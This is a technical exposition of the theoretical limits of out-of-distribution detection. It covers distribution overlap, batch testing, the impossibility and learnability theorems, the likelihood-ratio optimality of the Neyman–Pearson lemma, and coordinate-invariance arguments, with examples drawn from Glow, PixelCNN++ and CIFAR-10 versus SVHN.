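Overlap limits a detector less if it can judge a batch of inputs together. Suppose n independent inputs all come from P or all come from Q. If P is N(0, 1) and Q is N(m, 1), the batch's average contains all the information about its source. The average multiplied by √n follows N(0, 1) if the source is P and N(m√n, 1) if the source is Q. A batch of n inputs with a shift of m is therefore exactly as informative as one input with a shift of m√n.

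With m = 0.5, testing 25 inputs together is equivalent to testing a single input with m = 2.5. The overlap falls from 0.80 to 0.21, and the best possible AUROC rises from 0.64 to about 0.96. With 100 inputs, the best possible AUROC is 0.9998.

If single inputs overlap, batches of any finite size also overlap, so no finite batch allows perfect detection. Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove that the overlap of a batch is at least the product of the overlaps of the single inputs. They use coupling, a way of drawing from two distributions jointly. The overlap of P and Q is the highest probability with which a joint draw can produce the same input from both. If each of n independent joint draws does so with probability 0.80, the two batches are identical with probability 0.80^n, so their overlap is at least 0.80^n. For 25 inputs this bound is only 0.004, far below the true overlap of 0.21, but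 it is above zero for every finite n.

Chakraborty and colleagues use batches to argue that machine-written text is nearly always detectable, given enough of it. They state that reliable detection requires a number of samples proportional to 1/D², but their proof shows only that this many are sufficient. Sometimes far fewer are enough. When D = 0.01 and P and Q are normal distributions with equal variances, an AUROC of 0.95 takes about 8,600 inputs. If Q instead behaves like P except that, 1% of the time, it produces something P never could, the same AUROC takes about 230 inputs, because a single impossible input identifies the source as Q.

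In one of their experiments, giving a simple word-count classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores behaved like the normal distributions above, a second text would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81, so the classifier probably also gained from something else, such as the way the researchers built the pairs.

These gains depend on the samples being independent. Twenty-five copies of one input contain no more information than the original, and real batches often fall between copies and independent draws. Sadasivan and colleagues object that sentences in a document are correlated and that a teacher can hardly ask a student for several essays per assignment. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent samples, where the number required grows with the strength of the dependence.

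The assumption of a common source matters even more. It can be reasonable when a hospital wants to know whether a new EEG machine produces the same kind of signal as the old one, since all recordings from the new machine share whatever is different about it. But as Zhang and colleagues note, a detector that screens inputs for a classifier has to decide about each input separately, because the classifier will act on each one separately and the other inputs may come from any source.

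Averaging can make detection worse when only some inputs in a batch are out-of-distribution. If a batch contains 24 inputs from N(0, 1) and one from N(0.5, 1), that one input raises the expected average by only 0.02. A detector that uses averages to distinguish such batches from clean ones has an AUROC of 0.53, compared with 0.64 for judging the out-of-distribution input alone. Even when the detector correctly flags a batch, it doesn't identify which of the 25 inputs to discard.

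## Why no detector works against every out-distribution

When P and Q overlap, even someone who knows both exactly cannot separate their samples perfectly. Out-of-distribution detection adds a separate difficulty, because an engineer has to choose a score without knowing Q. Zhang and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that almost any score fails completely against some Q. This includes scores that use the true density of P, so a better model of P does not rule out the failure.

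### How two distributions can have the same scores

Suppose P can produce four inputs, and the score is the exact NLL under P.

| Input | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under P | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| NLL under P | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Probability under Q | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Under both P and Q, the NLL is 1.20 with probability 0.6 and 1.61 with probability 0.4. Every threshold therefore flags the same share of inputs from P as from Q, and the AUROC is 0.5. But the distributions differ, so someone who knew Q could flag B and D, which would catch 75% of the inputs from Q at a false positive rate of 50%.

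The general proof constructs Q in the same way. For each value t of the score, P has a conditional distribution over the inputs that share this value. Choose a set A_t of these inputs whose conditional probability, a, is strictly between 0 and 1. Multiply the probability of every input in A_t by some λ between 0 and 1. Then divide the probabilities of all inputs with score t by

λa + 1 − a,

so that they again add up to one. Finally, give each score value the same overall probability as before. Inputs in A_t are now less likely than under P and the others are more likely, so Q differs from P. But mass has moved only among inputs that share a score, so the distribution of scores has not changed. In the table, A_t contains A for the lower score and C for the higher one, with a = 1/2 and λ = 1/3.

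This can happen even when P and Q are very different. If A_t has a conditional probability of 99% at every score value and λ is close to zero, P and Q overlap by only about 1%. Flagging everything outside these sets would then separate P from Q almost perfectly, but the original score would still have an AUROC of 0.5.

### Scores that identify every input

The proof assumes that, with positive probability under P, an input cannot be identified from its score alone, a condition Zhang and colleagues call non-degeneracy. The assumption fails if every input has a different score. For example, if P has density e^(−x) on the positive numbers, the NLL of x is x, so any other distribution on the positive numbers has a different distribution of scores.

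That does not make the NLL a good detector. If Q always produces the value 0.1, the NLL ranks it as more normal than about 90% of the draws from P, and the AUROC is about 0.10. If Q always produces the median of P, about 0.69, the AUROC is exactly 0.5. A score can identify every input, and so lose no information, without ranking draws from Q as more anomalous than draws from P.

Zhang and colleagues motivate their result by comparing a score to a projection of many dimensions onto one, which must give some different points the same value. A single number can encode two coordinates without loss, though, for instance by interleaving their digits. No continuous function can do this, and computers store scores with limited precision. A 64-bit score has at most 2^64 values, whereas there are 2^24,576 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. If P can produce more than 2^64 of these images, at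 least two share a score, and the assumption holds.

Even without this assumption, no score can do well against every out-distribution. Suppose an out-distribution always produces the same input y, and y was itself drawn at random from the in-distribution P. Comparing y with an in-distribution input then means comparing two draws from P, so the AUROC averaged over y is 0.5 for every score. Any gain over 0.5 against some of these out-distributions comes with an equal loss against others.

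### The Gaussian example, and typicality

The planar Gaussian and its copy on the diagonal work in the same way. All points at a given distance from the origin have the same NLL, and Q differs from P only in how it distributes probability among those points. Zhang and colleagues give a second example with this property, which takes a point (x₁, x₂) drawn from P and changes the sign of x₂ if the coordinates have opposite signs. All the resulting points lie in the upper right and lower left quadrants, where their density is twice that of P.

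| Q | Distribution overlap | AUROC of the NLL | Best possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs made to match | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Moved onto the diagonal | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Checking whether the signs match achieves the AUROC of 0.75 in the first row. But this check fails against another Q, which takes draws from P and makes x₁ positive. Half of those points have matching signs, just as under P, so the check's AUROC is 0.5.

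The typicality score of Nalisnick and colleagues, which measures how far an input's NLL is from the average NLL of the training data, also fails on both examples in the table. The score is a function of the NLL, so if the NLL has the same distribution under P and Q, the score does too.

Zhang and colleagues make the broader claim that typicality is no better than chance whenever the log-probability is no better than chance. They reason that the average is a constant, so typicality only shifts and rescales the scores. But typicality also takes an absolute value, which can change the ranking. Suppose inputs from P nearly always have NLLs between 9 and 11, with an average of 10, while half the inputs from Q have an NLL of 5 and half have an NLL of 15. The AUROC of the NLL is about 0.5, because half the inputs from Q rank above nearly all inputs from P and half rank below them. The AUROC of typicality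 is nearly 1. Typicality is no better than chance when the two distributions of NLLs are identical, but an AUROC of 0.5 for the NLL does not show that they are.

### Using several scores

If a score misses one Q, it also misses many others, since different values of λ give different distributions. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this and concludes that detectors should compute several statistics. Its method, DISC, adds noise to an input at several strengths, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and compares the noisy and denoised versions using several measures.

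They tested DISC on CIFAR-10 and five kinds of foreign or altered images, such as butterflies, handwritten digits and flipped CIFAR-10 photographs. A small network trained on labelled examples could identify the kind of image from DISC's statistics with 71% accuracy, compared with 53% for the best single score. Combining all the single scores also gave 71%, so most of the gain on this dataset came from using several numbers rather than from the diffusion model. For ordinary detection, DISC's average AUROC was 0.826, slightly below the best single score's 0.842.

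Using several statistics preserves more information than using one, but the limit remains. To rank inputs from normal to anomalous, Jaziri and colleagues have to reduce their statistics to a single anomaly score, and Proposition 1 applies to that score if different inputs can receive the same one. They recommend choosing statistics to suit the shifts that matter in a given application.

### Learning from examples of P alone

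Any Q with the same distribution of NLLs as P must lie inside the support of P, because the NLL is infinite everywhere else. If P and Q have disjoint supports, the exact NLL under P separates them perfectly. In practice, people have only a sample from P. Fang and colleagues study whether any algorithm can learn a good detector from such a sample.

In their framework, the algorithm must work for every pair (P, Q) in some set, without knowing which pair it faces. It receives n examples from P and chooses a rule from a fixed collection. If a share α of later inputs comes from Q, the risk of a rule is

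(1 − α) × false positive rate + α × miss rate.

The simplest version has one in-distribution class and weights both errors equally. Detection is learnable if some algorithm's expected risk exceeds the lowest risk of any detector in the collection by at most ε(n), which shrinks to zero as n grows. The same ε(n) must work for every pair in the set and every proportion α.

Let R(α) be the lowest risk that any rule in the collection can achieve at proportion α. Fang and colleagues prove that learnability requires

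R(α) = (1 − α) R(0) + α R(1).

The algorithm receives only examples from P, so its choice of rule cannot depend on α, and its expected risk is a straight line in α for every n. If these lines approach R at every α, R must also be a straight line. R is a straight line exactly when a single rule can come arbitrarily close to both the lowest false positive rate and the lowest miss rate.

Overlap violates this condition. Accepting everything gives a false positive rate of zero, and flagging everything gives a miss rate of zero. If the collection contains both rules, R(0) and R(1) are zero, and the straight line between them is zero throughout. But when P and Q overlap, the Bayes error is positive for every α between 0 and 1. For the uniform distributions on [0, 1] and [0.8, 1.8],

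R(α) = 0.2 × min(α, 1 − α),

which rises to 0.1 in the middle and falls again. This is the argument of Lemma 1. Theorem 4 extends it to the set of all possible pairs, where detection is not learnable unless every rule in the collection flags the same inputs.

The AUROC does not depend on α, so Fang and colleagues need a different argument for it. Suppose P produces x and y with probability 1/2 each, and Q either always produces x or always produces y. If Q produces x, the best ranking places x as less normal than y and has an AUROC of 0.75. If Q produces y, the same ranking has an AUROC of only 0.25. The opposite ranking has these values reversed, and examples from P can't be used to determine which ranking is better. By Theorem 6, no algorithm can learn to achieve the best AUROC for every pair of P and Q if the available rankings include two that put some pair of inputs in opposite orders.

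### Why disjoint supports are not enough

If P and Q have disjoint supports, a detector that accepts exactly the support of P makes no errors, but learning that support is difficult. Fang and colleagues prove in Theorems 5 and 7 that finite VC dimension in a collection of rules or rankings is generally not enough for learning to succeed. The VC dimension of a collection of rules is the largest number of inputs that they can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees that supervised learning works because the training data include examples of both answers, but here the data contain only inputs from P. Theorem 5 also assumes that every input has at least one rule that flags it and that there is no limit to how many inputs a rule can accept. Theorem 7 makes similar assumptions about rankings.

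For fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues show that some network size makes detection learnable for all disjoint pairs if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the guarantee has little practical value because a rule that accepts only images in its training set would also succeed in the limit. That rule would never accept an out-of-distribution image, and its false positive rate would approach zero as the sample came to cover nearly all of P. But with 50,000 training images, it would flag almost every new photograph.

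Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, ask whether the standard definition of learnability is too strict. That definition, which they call *uniform* learning, requires one sample size to be enough for every pair. In *non-uniform* learning, the algorithm determines when to stop drawing examples, and some pairs may require far more than others. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that disjoint supports are not enough for learnability even in the non-uniform setting with any rule allowed.

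Their proof places Q in a gap that the algorithm cannot detect. Let P be uniform on [0, 1]. Let P′ be the same except that it never produces values in a gap of width w, and produces the number 3 with probability w instead. Q always produces one value y inside the gap, so its support is disjoint from that of P′. For any sample size, w can be made small enough that a sample from P almost never includes a value in the gap. The algorithm then nearly always receives the same data, and chooses the same rule, whether the source is P or P′.

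Suppose the algorithm's expected risk is at most r for every pair. If it accepts y with probability c, its risk under P′ is at least about αc, so c can be at most r/α. The gap could be anywhere, so this limit applies to every y in [0, 1]. When the source is P, the algorithm must then flag at least a share 1 − r/α of the insiders on average, which gives

r ≥ (1 − α)(1 − r/α), and therefore r ≥ α(1 − α).

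When half of all inputs come from Q, the expected risk for some pair is at least 0.25, however much data the algorithm collects. The construction also disproves a conjecture, from an earlier version of the work by Fang and colleagues, that detection is learnable if the rules are simple enough for supervised learning and one of them is nearly best for both P and Q in each pair.

### Restrictions that make detection learnable

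Garov and Chaudhuri then examine what else an algorithm would need to know about P and Q.

| What is known | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | Impossible | Impossible |
| Supports more than a distance τ apart | Possible | Possible if the support of P has a bounded diameter |
| Disjoint supports, and P or Q has a density that changes gradually | Possible | Possible if the support of P has a bounded diameter |
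| Disjoint supports, and the support of P is convex | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and P has an ordinary density | Possible | Impossible in two or more dimensions, even with a bounded diameter |

If the supports are more than τ apart, the algorithm can accept everything within τ of a training example. It then never accepts an out-of-distribution point, and its false positive rate falls as examples accumulate. For uniform learning, the proof divides the region that can contain the support of P into small cubes and requires enough examples to reach every cube with a substantial share of the mass. In d dimensions, with a support of diameter R, there can be as many as (2√d × R/τ)^d cubes. For images with 3,072 values and R ten times τ, that is about 10^9,353. This number comes from an upper bound, and data concentrated in a small part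 of the space might need far fewer examples, but the theorem does not explain why detectors work with the sample sizes available in practice.

A density f "changes gradually" if it is Hölder continuous, meaning that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C|x − y|^γ for known constants C and γ. If Q has such a density and its support is disjoint from that of P, little of Q can lie close to a training example. If P has such a density, the algorithm can estimate it and accept the regions where it is high. This method is close to Bishop's 1994 recipe, so the theorem gives that recipe some justification when P and Q have disjoint supports.

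Fang and colleagues identify two further cases. In the first, only finitely many in-distributions are possible and the inputs are bounded. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each P, a single rule can be nearly best for P and every Q that might accompany it. In the second, an equal mixture of P and Q must have a density between 1/b and b, for some fixed b, on a region of finite size. Some rule must also make no errors, and the collection of rules cannot be too complex. The upper limit on the density prevents Q from concentrating in a tiny gap the way it does in Garov and Chaudhuri's proof.

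### Three different limits

Impossibility results about detection therefore have three sources, each with its own remedy.

| Limit | Example | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q share mass | Uniform distributions on [0, 1] and [0.8, 1.8] | Judging several inputs from one source together |
| The score discards information | A planar Gaussian and its copy on the diagonal, scored by the NLL | A different score |
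| Q is unknown during training | A uniform distribution with outsiders in an unknown gap | Restrictions on Q, or examples of it |

Each limit can occur without the others. On the diagonal, P and Q share no mass, and someone who knew Q could choose a perfect score. In the gap example, the exact NLL under P′ would be perfect, but no one can tell from the sample where the gap is. With the uniform distributions, even someone who knows everything about both sources will make some errors.

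Overlap is a harder problem when the proportion α is unknown. Garov and Chaudhuri note that if α is fixed and known, detection can be learnable for some sets that include overlapping pairs, because the algorithm no longer has to approach the lowest risk at every proportion. Its risk still can't go below the Bayes error. They also show that knowing α makes no difference to learnability if a perfect rule exists for every pair.

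Proposition 1 does not explain the 2018 result. It guarantees that some Q gives an AUROC of 0.5, whereas Glow's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN is far lower.

### Choosing which out-distributions matter

No detector in use faces every possible Q. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that the theorems concern the worst case, in which an adversary picks the pair of distributions to defeat the algorithm, and that benchmarks have no such adversary. They suspect that an average-case analysis would be more encouraging. This is a reasonable answer to the impossibility theorems, since a detector is unlikely to encounter a machine that produces one value inside an invisible gap. But it works only if someone specifies which out-distributions the detector is likely to face. Zhang and colleagues argue that comparing scores is useful only when researchers have defined and standardized this set of out-distributions.

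Averaging a detector's AUROC over a family of out-distributions requires a weight for each member. The weighted average equals the AUROC against the mixture of the members with those weights, so choosing the family and its weights amounts to choosing a single Q. If the mixture has density q̄, ranking inputs by the likelihood ratio p(x)/q̄(x) gives the highest average AUROC.

A high average can also include a serious failure. A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 against nine out-distributions and 0.06 against a tenth has an average of 0.90. If the tenth is the one that causes harm, the worst result in the family is a better criterion than the average. If members of the family overlap with P, choosing a threshold also requires knowing the proportion of outsiders and the relative harm of the two errors.

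Engineers at a hospital that uses a classifier to read EEG recordings could list the faults they expect, such as a wrong sampling rate, an unexpected filter or a different reference electrode, and estimate how often each occurs and how badly it affects the classifier. They could then choose a detection score suited to those faults, but it might still miss a fault that nobody had listed.

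## Why the true density may not be the best score

If the hospital engineers settle on a single fault, such as a wrong sampling rate, and can describe the recordings it produces, they know Q. Statisticians have known the best score for this case since 1933, and it uses the densities of both P and Q. The NLL under P uses only the density of P, so even a perfect model of P can make a poor detector.

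### The best score against a known Q

Consider a test that flags x whenever q(x) > k · p(x), for some fixed k ≥ 0, and let F be the set of inputs it flags. Let G be the set that some other test flags, with a false positive rate no higher than that of F. The difference q − kp is positive everywhere in F and zero or negative everywhere else. Going from G to F therefore adds only inputs where the difference is positive and drops only inputs where it is not, so

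Q(F) − k P(F) ≥ Q(G) − k P(G).

Rearranging gives Q(F) − Q(G) ≥ k (P(F) − P(G)), and the right-hand side is at least zero, so the first test catches at least as large a share of the outsiders as the second. This result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma. As k varies, the test traces the ROC curve of the likelihood ratio p/q. No other score's curve rises above it, so the ratio has the highest AUROC.

The same ratio determines how likely it is that x came from Q. If a share α of all inputs comes from Q, Bayes' rule gives this probability as

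α q(x) / (α q(x) + (1 − α) p(x)),

which depends on x only through p(x)/q(x). Changing α moves the threshold but leaves the order of the inputs alone.

Since the AUROC depends only on that order, p by itself is an optimal score if it ranks inputs as p/q does. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) show that this requires all inputs with the same p to have the same q, and p/q to rise with p. A uniform Q meets both conditions, because p/q is then proportional to p. Bishop (1994) used a uniform Q to justify thresholding the density, and Järve and colleagues extend the argument to the whole ROC curve.

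A uniform Q is sufficient but not necessary. If P = N(0, 1) and Q = N(0, σ²), then

p(x)/q(x) = σ exp(−(1 − 1/σ²) x²/2).

When σ is greater than 1, this ratio is highest at zero and falls on both sides, as p does, so the NLL is optimal against any wider Gaussian with the same centre. When σ is less than 1, the ratio is lowest at zero and rises on both sides, so the NLL ranks the inputs in the reverse of the optimal order.

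### A narrow distribution inside a wide one

Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, use the case of σ < 1 to argue that the 2018 result is not a paradox. Suppose P is N(0, 1) and Q is N(0, σ²) with σ = 0.1. Under a perfect model of P, the average NLL is 1.42 nats for draws from P and 0.92 nats for draws from Q, so the out-of-distribution draws have the higher average log-likelihood.

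The AUROC of the NLL is the chance that a draw Y from Q is further from zero than a draw X from P. Writing Y as 0.1 × Z, with Z a standard Gaussian, turns this into the chance that |X/Z| is below 0.1. The quotient of two independent standard Gaussians follows a Cauchy distribution, so

AUROC = (2/π) arctan(0.1) ≈ 0.06.

The likelihood ratio reverses the order and flags values close to zero, which gives an AUROC of 0.94. Overlap explains little of the failure, because these two distributions share about 20% of their mass, which limits the AUROC to at most 0.98.

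With many dimensions, a much smaller difference has the same effect. Suppose P is a standard Gaussian with 3,072 coordinates, and Q is the same except that each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.95. A single coordinate hardly distinguishes them, but with all 3,072, the NLL has an AUROC of about 0.002 and the ratio has one of about 0.998.

Zhang and Wischik separate outlier detection from out-of-distribution detection, two tasks that scoring by NLL tends to blur. An outlier is a value that P seldom produces, and a low density is a reasonable sign of one. An out-of-distribution input is a draw from some other source, which may produce values that are ordinary under P. In the one-dimensional example, 0.05 is not an outlier, yet it is about nine times as probable under Q as under P. Nalisnick and colleagues had suggested in 2018 that SVHN lies inside CIFAR-10 in much this way, with a similar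 mean and a smaller variance. The Gaussian example shows that the NLL would fail in such a case even with a perfect model, but it can't show that the true CIFAR-10 distribution gives house numbers any density.

### A wrong model that beats the right one

Zhang and colleagues draw a further consequence from the lemma. If the supports overlap, a wrong model of P can detect better than the true density. They construct one by rescaling the likelihood ratio so that it integrates to one:

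m(x) = (1/C) · p(x)/q(x), where C = ∫ p(x)/q(x) dx.

The NLL under m ranks inputs as the likelihood ratio does, so it is the best possible score.

Take P = N(0, 1) and Q = N(1, 4), with a mean of 1 and a variance of 4. Up to a constant, the logarithm of p/q is

−3x²/8 − x/4 = −(3/8)(x + 1/3)² + 1/24,

which makes m a Gaussian with mean −1/3 and variance 4/3. The true density has an AUROC of 0.735 against this Q, and the wrong model has 0.744. The wrong model's centre has moved away from Q, so it starts flagging values sooner on the side where outsiders are more common. It pays for this with a worse fit, since its average NLL on draws from P is higher by 0.06.

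The construction needs C to be finite, which Zhang and colleagues assume. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where it is not. For P = N(0, 1) and Q = N(2, 1), the ratio is exp(2 − 2x), which grows without limit towards the left, so C is infinite. No density on the line can give this ranking, because it would have to keep falling from one end of the line to the other, and the area under such a curve is infinite. Wrong models can still come arbitrarily close to the optimum. Among models of the form N(μ, 1), Li and colleagues find that the best μ for detection is minus infinity. The true value, μ = 0, gives an AUROC of 0.855, while μ = −1 already gives 0.919, against a limit of 0.921. For digital images, C is finite whenever q is positive for every image, because it is a sum over finitely many images.

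Zhang and colleagues also state that m is strictly better than P whenever the two differ, on the grounds that the most powerful test is unique. This is too strong, because m can be strictly better only if it ranks inputs differently from P, and two different densities can give the same ranking. For example, when Q = N(0, 4), the construction gives m = N(0, 4/3). This differs from P, but both densities rank values by their distance from zero, so both have an AUROC of 0.705.

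One argument against the view that house numbers really are likely under the CIFAR-10 distribution is that this view requires the two distributions to overlap, and overlap lets a bad model beat a perfect one at detection. But this happens with N(0, 1) and N(1, 4), and nothing about that pair is implausible. A density that ignores the out-distribution q will usually do worse at detection than one built with q in mind, so the perfect model's loss is weak evidence about any particular pair of datasets.

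Building such a model also requires knowledge of Q. Against the mirror image N(−1, 4), the wrong model N(−1/3, 4/3) has an AUROC of only 0.705, while the true density still has 0.735. Someone who doesn't know which side the out-of-distribution data will fall on should prefer the true density, because its average AUROC over the two cases is higher.

If P and Q have disjoint supports, a wrong model has nothing to gain, because the exact NLL under P already separates them perfectly.

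Experiments with fitted models also show that a better model of the data can be a worse detector. Zhang and colleagues found this with a partly trained Glow. Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class to the features that an image classifier, ResNet-50, computes from ImageNet photographs. As they gradually replaced the estimated covariance matrix with the identity matrix, the likelihood of ImageNet features fell, while the AUROC for detecting photographs of other kinds of object rose steadily. They also trained normalizing flows of several sizes on CelebA and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The flows with the lowest likelihoods detected poorly, but beyond some point the AUROC declined as the likelihood improved. These results show that likelihood on held-out data is an unreliable guide to which of several imperfect models will make the best detector. They don't show that another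 score would beat the true density, because none of these models is the true density.

### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh raise a different objection to density scores, which is that a density depends on how the inputs are represented. The same photograph can be stored as raw pixel values or in another format from which the pixels can be recovered exactly. They therefore propose that, with unlimited data and model capacity, an anomaly detector's result should not change under any continuous, invertible change of representation.

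Density scores violate the principle. If an invertible function f turns x into z = f(x), the change-of-variables formula used for flows gives

density of z at f(x) = p(x) / |det J(x)|,

where the determinant again measures how much f stretches the space around x. Rescaling every coordinate by the same constant preserves the order of the densities, but stretching some regions more than others can change it.

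Suppose a dart lands uniformly at random on a round board of radius 1. Its distance x from the centre has density 2x, because the board has more area at larger distances. Someone could equally well record x² or x⁴, since either determines x.

| Recorded value | Density | At x = 0.2 | At x = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2x | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| x² | 2x / 2x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 2x / 4x³ = 1/(2x²) | 12.5 | 0.78 |

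Suppose a detector flags the 5% of darts with the lowest density. If its input were x, it would flag the darts within 0.22 of the centre. If its input were x⁴, it would flag those more than 0.97 from the centre. If its input were x², it would have no basis for flagging any of them.

Recording x² makes the density flat because x² is the cumulative distribution function (CDF) of the distance, the probability that a dart lands at least that close to the centre. Any continuous variable becomes uniform on [0, 1] when transformed by its own CDF. With several coordinates, the same method works if each coordinate is transformed by its CDF given the ones before it. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) applies this method to a search for a rare signal among background events that follow a standard Gaussian. After the transformation, the signal is concentrated at high values,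 but the background density is the same everywhere, so a search for low-density regions finds nothing. A typicality test fails too, because every input's log-density equals the average.

The x⁴ row is also an example of a general method. An f whose derivative is p(x)/s(x) gives each point x a chosen density s(x), because dividing p by this derivative leaves s. Le Lan and Dinh prove that changing only the last coordinate achieves this in any number of dimensions, provided that p is positive on a convex region and s is continuous and stays above some positive number. Even when the overall distribution is fixed, for example as a standard Gaussian, they can swap the densities of any two chosen points in two or more dimensions. They first make the distribution uniform, then rotate a small patch containing both points, with the rotation fading out towards the edge of the patch, and finally undo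 the first step.

In many dimensions, a modest transformation of this kind is enough to remove a large difference in density. In the 2018 experiment, Glow's average scores for SVHN and CIFAR-10 differed by 1.075 bits per dimension. A change of coordinates that stretched the space around each SVHN image by a factor of 2.1 in every direction, and left the space around CIFAR-10 images unchanged, would erase this difference.

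Zhang and colleagues reply that no such transformation can change the density at points outside the support of P, because the density there is zero and dividing zero by a positive number gives zero. If CIFAR-10 and SVHN have disjoint supports, the true density separates them perfectly in every coordinate system. This is correct, but it does not contradict the theorems, because Le Lan and Dinh assume that p is positive at every possible input. They defend the assumption by pointing out that the slightest Gaussian noise in either dataset would make it true, and that deep density models spread probability over the entire input space anyway.

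The second point is about the model, not the true distribution, but it limits how much the reply helps in practice. A fitted flow gives every image a positive density, so a real detector's ranking of images depends on the choice of coordinates even if the supports are disjoint.

The theorems apply only to densities. An invertible relabelling of discrete inputs leaves their probabilities unchanged, so it can't alter how PixelCNN++ ranks them. Yet PixelCNN++ also gives house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. Le Lan and Dinh respond that someone still has to decide which inputs count as distinct. Li and colleagues give an example where this decision changes which images a model flags. Suppose a dataset has photographs of 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, with as many dogs as cats in total. A model that learns the frequency of each breed gives a typical dog one hundredth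 of the probability of a typical cat, so it would flag dogs first. A model that distinguishes only dogs from cats gives both the same probability.

### The ratio as a density

The likelihood ratio satisfies the principle of invariance, because a change of coordinates divides p and q by the same determinant, which cancels. Suppose we record each input x as z = F(x), where F is the CDF of Q. The derivative of F is q, so the density of P in the new coordinates is p(x)/q(x), and Q becomes uniform. The best score against Q is therefore always the density of P in coordinates where Q is uniform. This holds even for N(0, 1) and N(2, 1), where no density over the original x gives the best ranking.

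Järve and colleagues conjecture that a space in which Q is uniform always exists. The one-coordinate-at-a-time construction produces one whenever Q has a positive density on a convex region, but using it requires knowing Q. An engineer who thresholds the density of raw pixels is in effect assuming that out-of-distribution inputs are spread evenly over pixel space, which no collection of real photographs is.

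### Likelihood-ratio methods as choices of Q

Several methods from 2019 onwards replace p with a ratio. Their authors had different motives, but each method amounts to a guess about Q.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built theirs from corrupted training data. They assume that an input consists of background and meaningful content, which are independent of each other, so that the likelihood is a product of two factors. To remove the background factor, they train a second model on copies of the training data in which each value has a fixed chance, usually 10% to 20%, of changing to a random other value. The noise should destroy the content and leave the background statistics intact. If both models describe the background equally well, it cancels in

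log p(x) − log p₀(x),

where p₀ is the model of the corrupted data. For PixelCNN++ trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on MNIST, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, it rose from 0.095 to 0.931.

Ren and colleagues wanted to recognize bacteria from fragments of DNA 250 letters long. They trained a model on ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. The likelihood depended heavily on how often the letters G and C occurred, which varies widely among bacteria. The likelihood's AUROC was 0.626, and the ratio raised this to 0.755. They chose the amount of noise using other out-distributions, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, so the results depend on some out-of-distribution examples, though not the ones in the test.

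Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, took the second distribution from an ordinary file compressor. If a lossless compressor such as PNG stores an image in L(x) bits, it acts like a model that gives the image probability 2^(−L(x)). Their score is

S(x) = NLL(x) − L(x),

with both terms in bits. A positive S means that a general-purpose compressor describes the image more briefly than the model does, which suggests that the image isn't the kind the model was trained on. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a compressor called FLIF, the AUROC for SVHN rose from 0.083 to 0.950, and for CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs in other categories, from 0.582 to 0.736.

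Part of that gain arises because Serrà and colleagues took their in-distribution scores from the training images, which the model had already fitted. When they treated unseen CIFAR-10 images as the out-distribution, S had an AUROC of 0.618 instead of the 0.5 that a sound test would give.

In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison with a PNG compressor. They also tried a third choice of Q, a model trained on the very broad image collection 80 Million Tiny Images. The table gives their AUROCs with Glow as the model of P.

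| In-distribution | Out-distribution | NLL alone | Ratio to PNG | Ratio to general Glow | Ratio to general PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 | 0.166 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 | 0.534 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.492 | 0.441 | 0.528 | 0.542 |

The compressor helps in the first row and hurts in the second. *Resultant* (2024) explains that subtracting L widens the gap between the average scores of in-distribution and out-of-distribution images only if the in-distribution images are harder to compress. House numbers compress well, so when they are the in-distribution data, the correction makes the more complex CIFAR-10 images look more normal than they should. *Resultant* therefore adds a penalty for images that are more complex than the average training image.

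The broad collection may well contain pictures like those in CIFAR-10, but in theory this does no damage. If the general distribution mixes P with other sources that have density r, in proportions a and 1 − a, the ratio is

p / (a p + (1 − a) r) = 1 / (a + (1 − a) r/p),

which rises with p/r. It ranks inputs exactly as a ratio to the other sources alone would.

The last column of the table is harder to reconcile with the lemma. A general PixelCNN++ is a good model of small images, yet dividing Glow's density by its density gives an AUROC of only 0.166 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Schirrmeister and colleagues attribute this to PixelCNN++ fitting the CIFAR photographs much better than Glow does, but house numbers only somewhat better. When both models are Glow, they make similar errors, and the ratio cancels them. If both models were close to the true densities, the architecture of the second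 would hardly matter. Likelihood ratios therefore succeed partly because they remove shared estimation error, and that part of their success does not prove that the true density of P would have failed.

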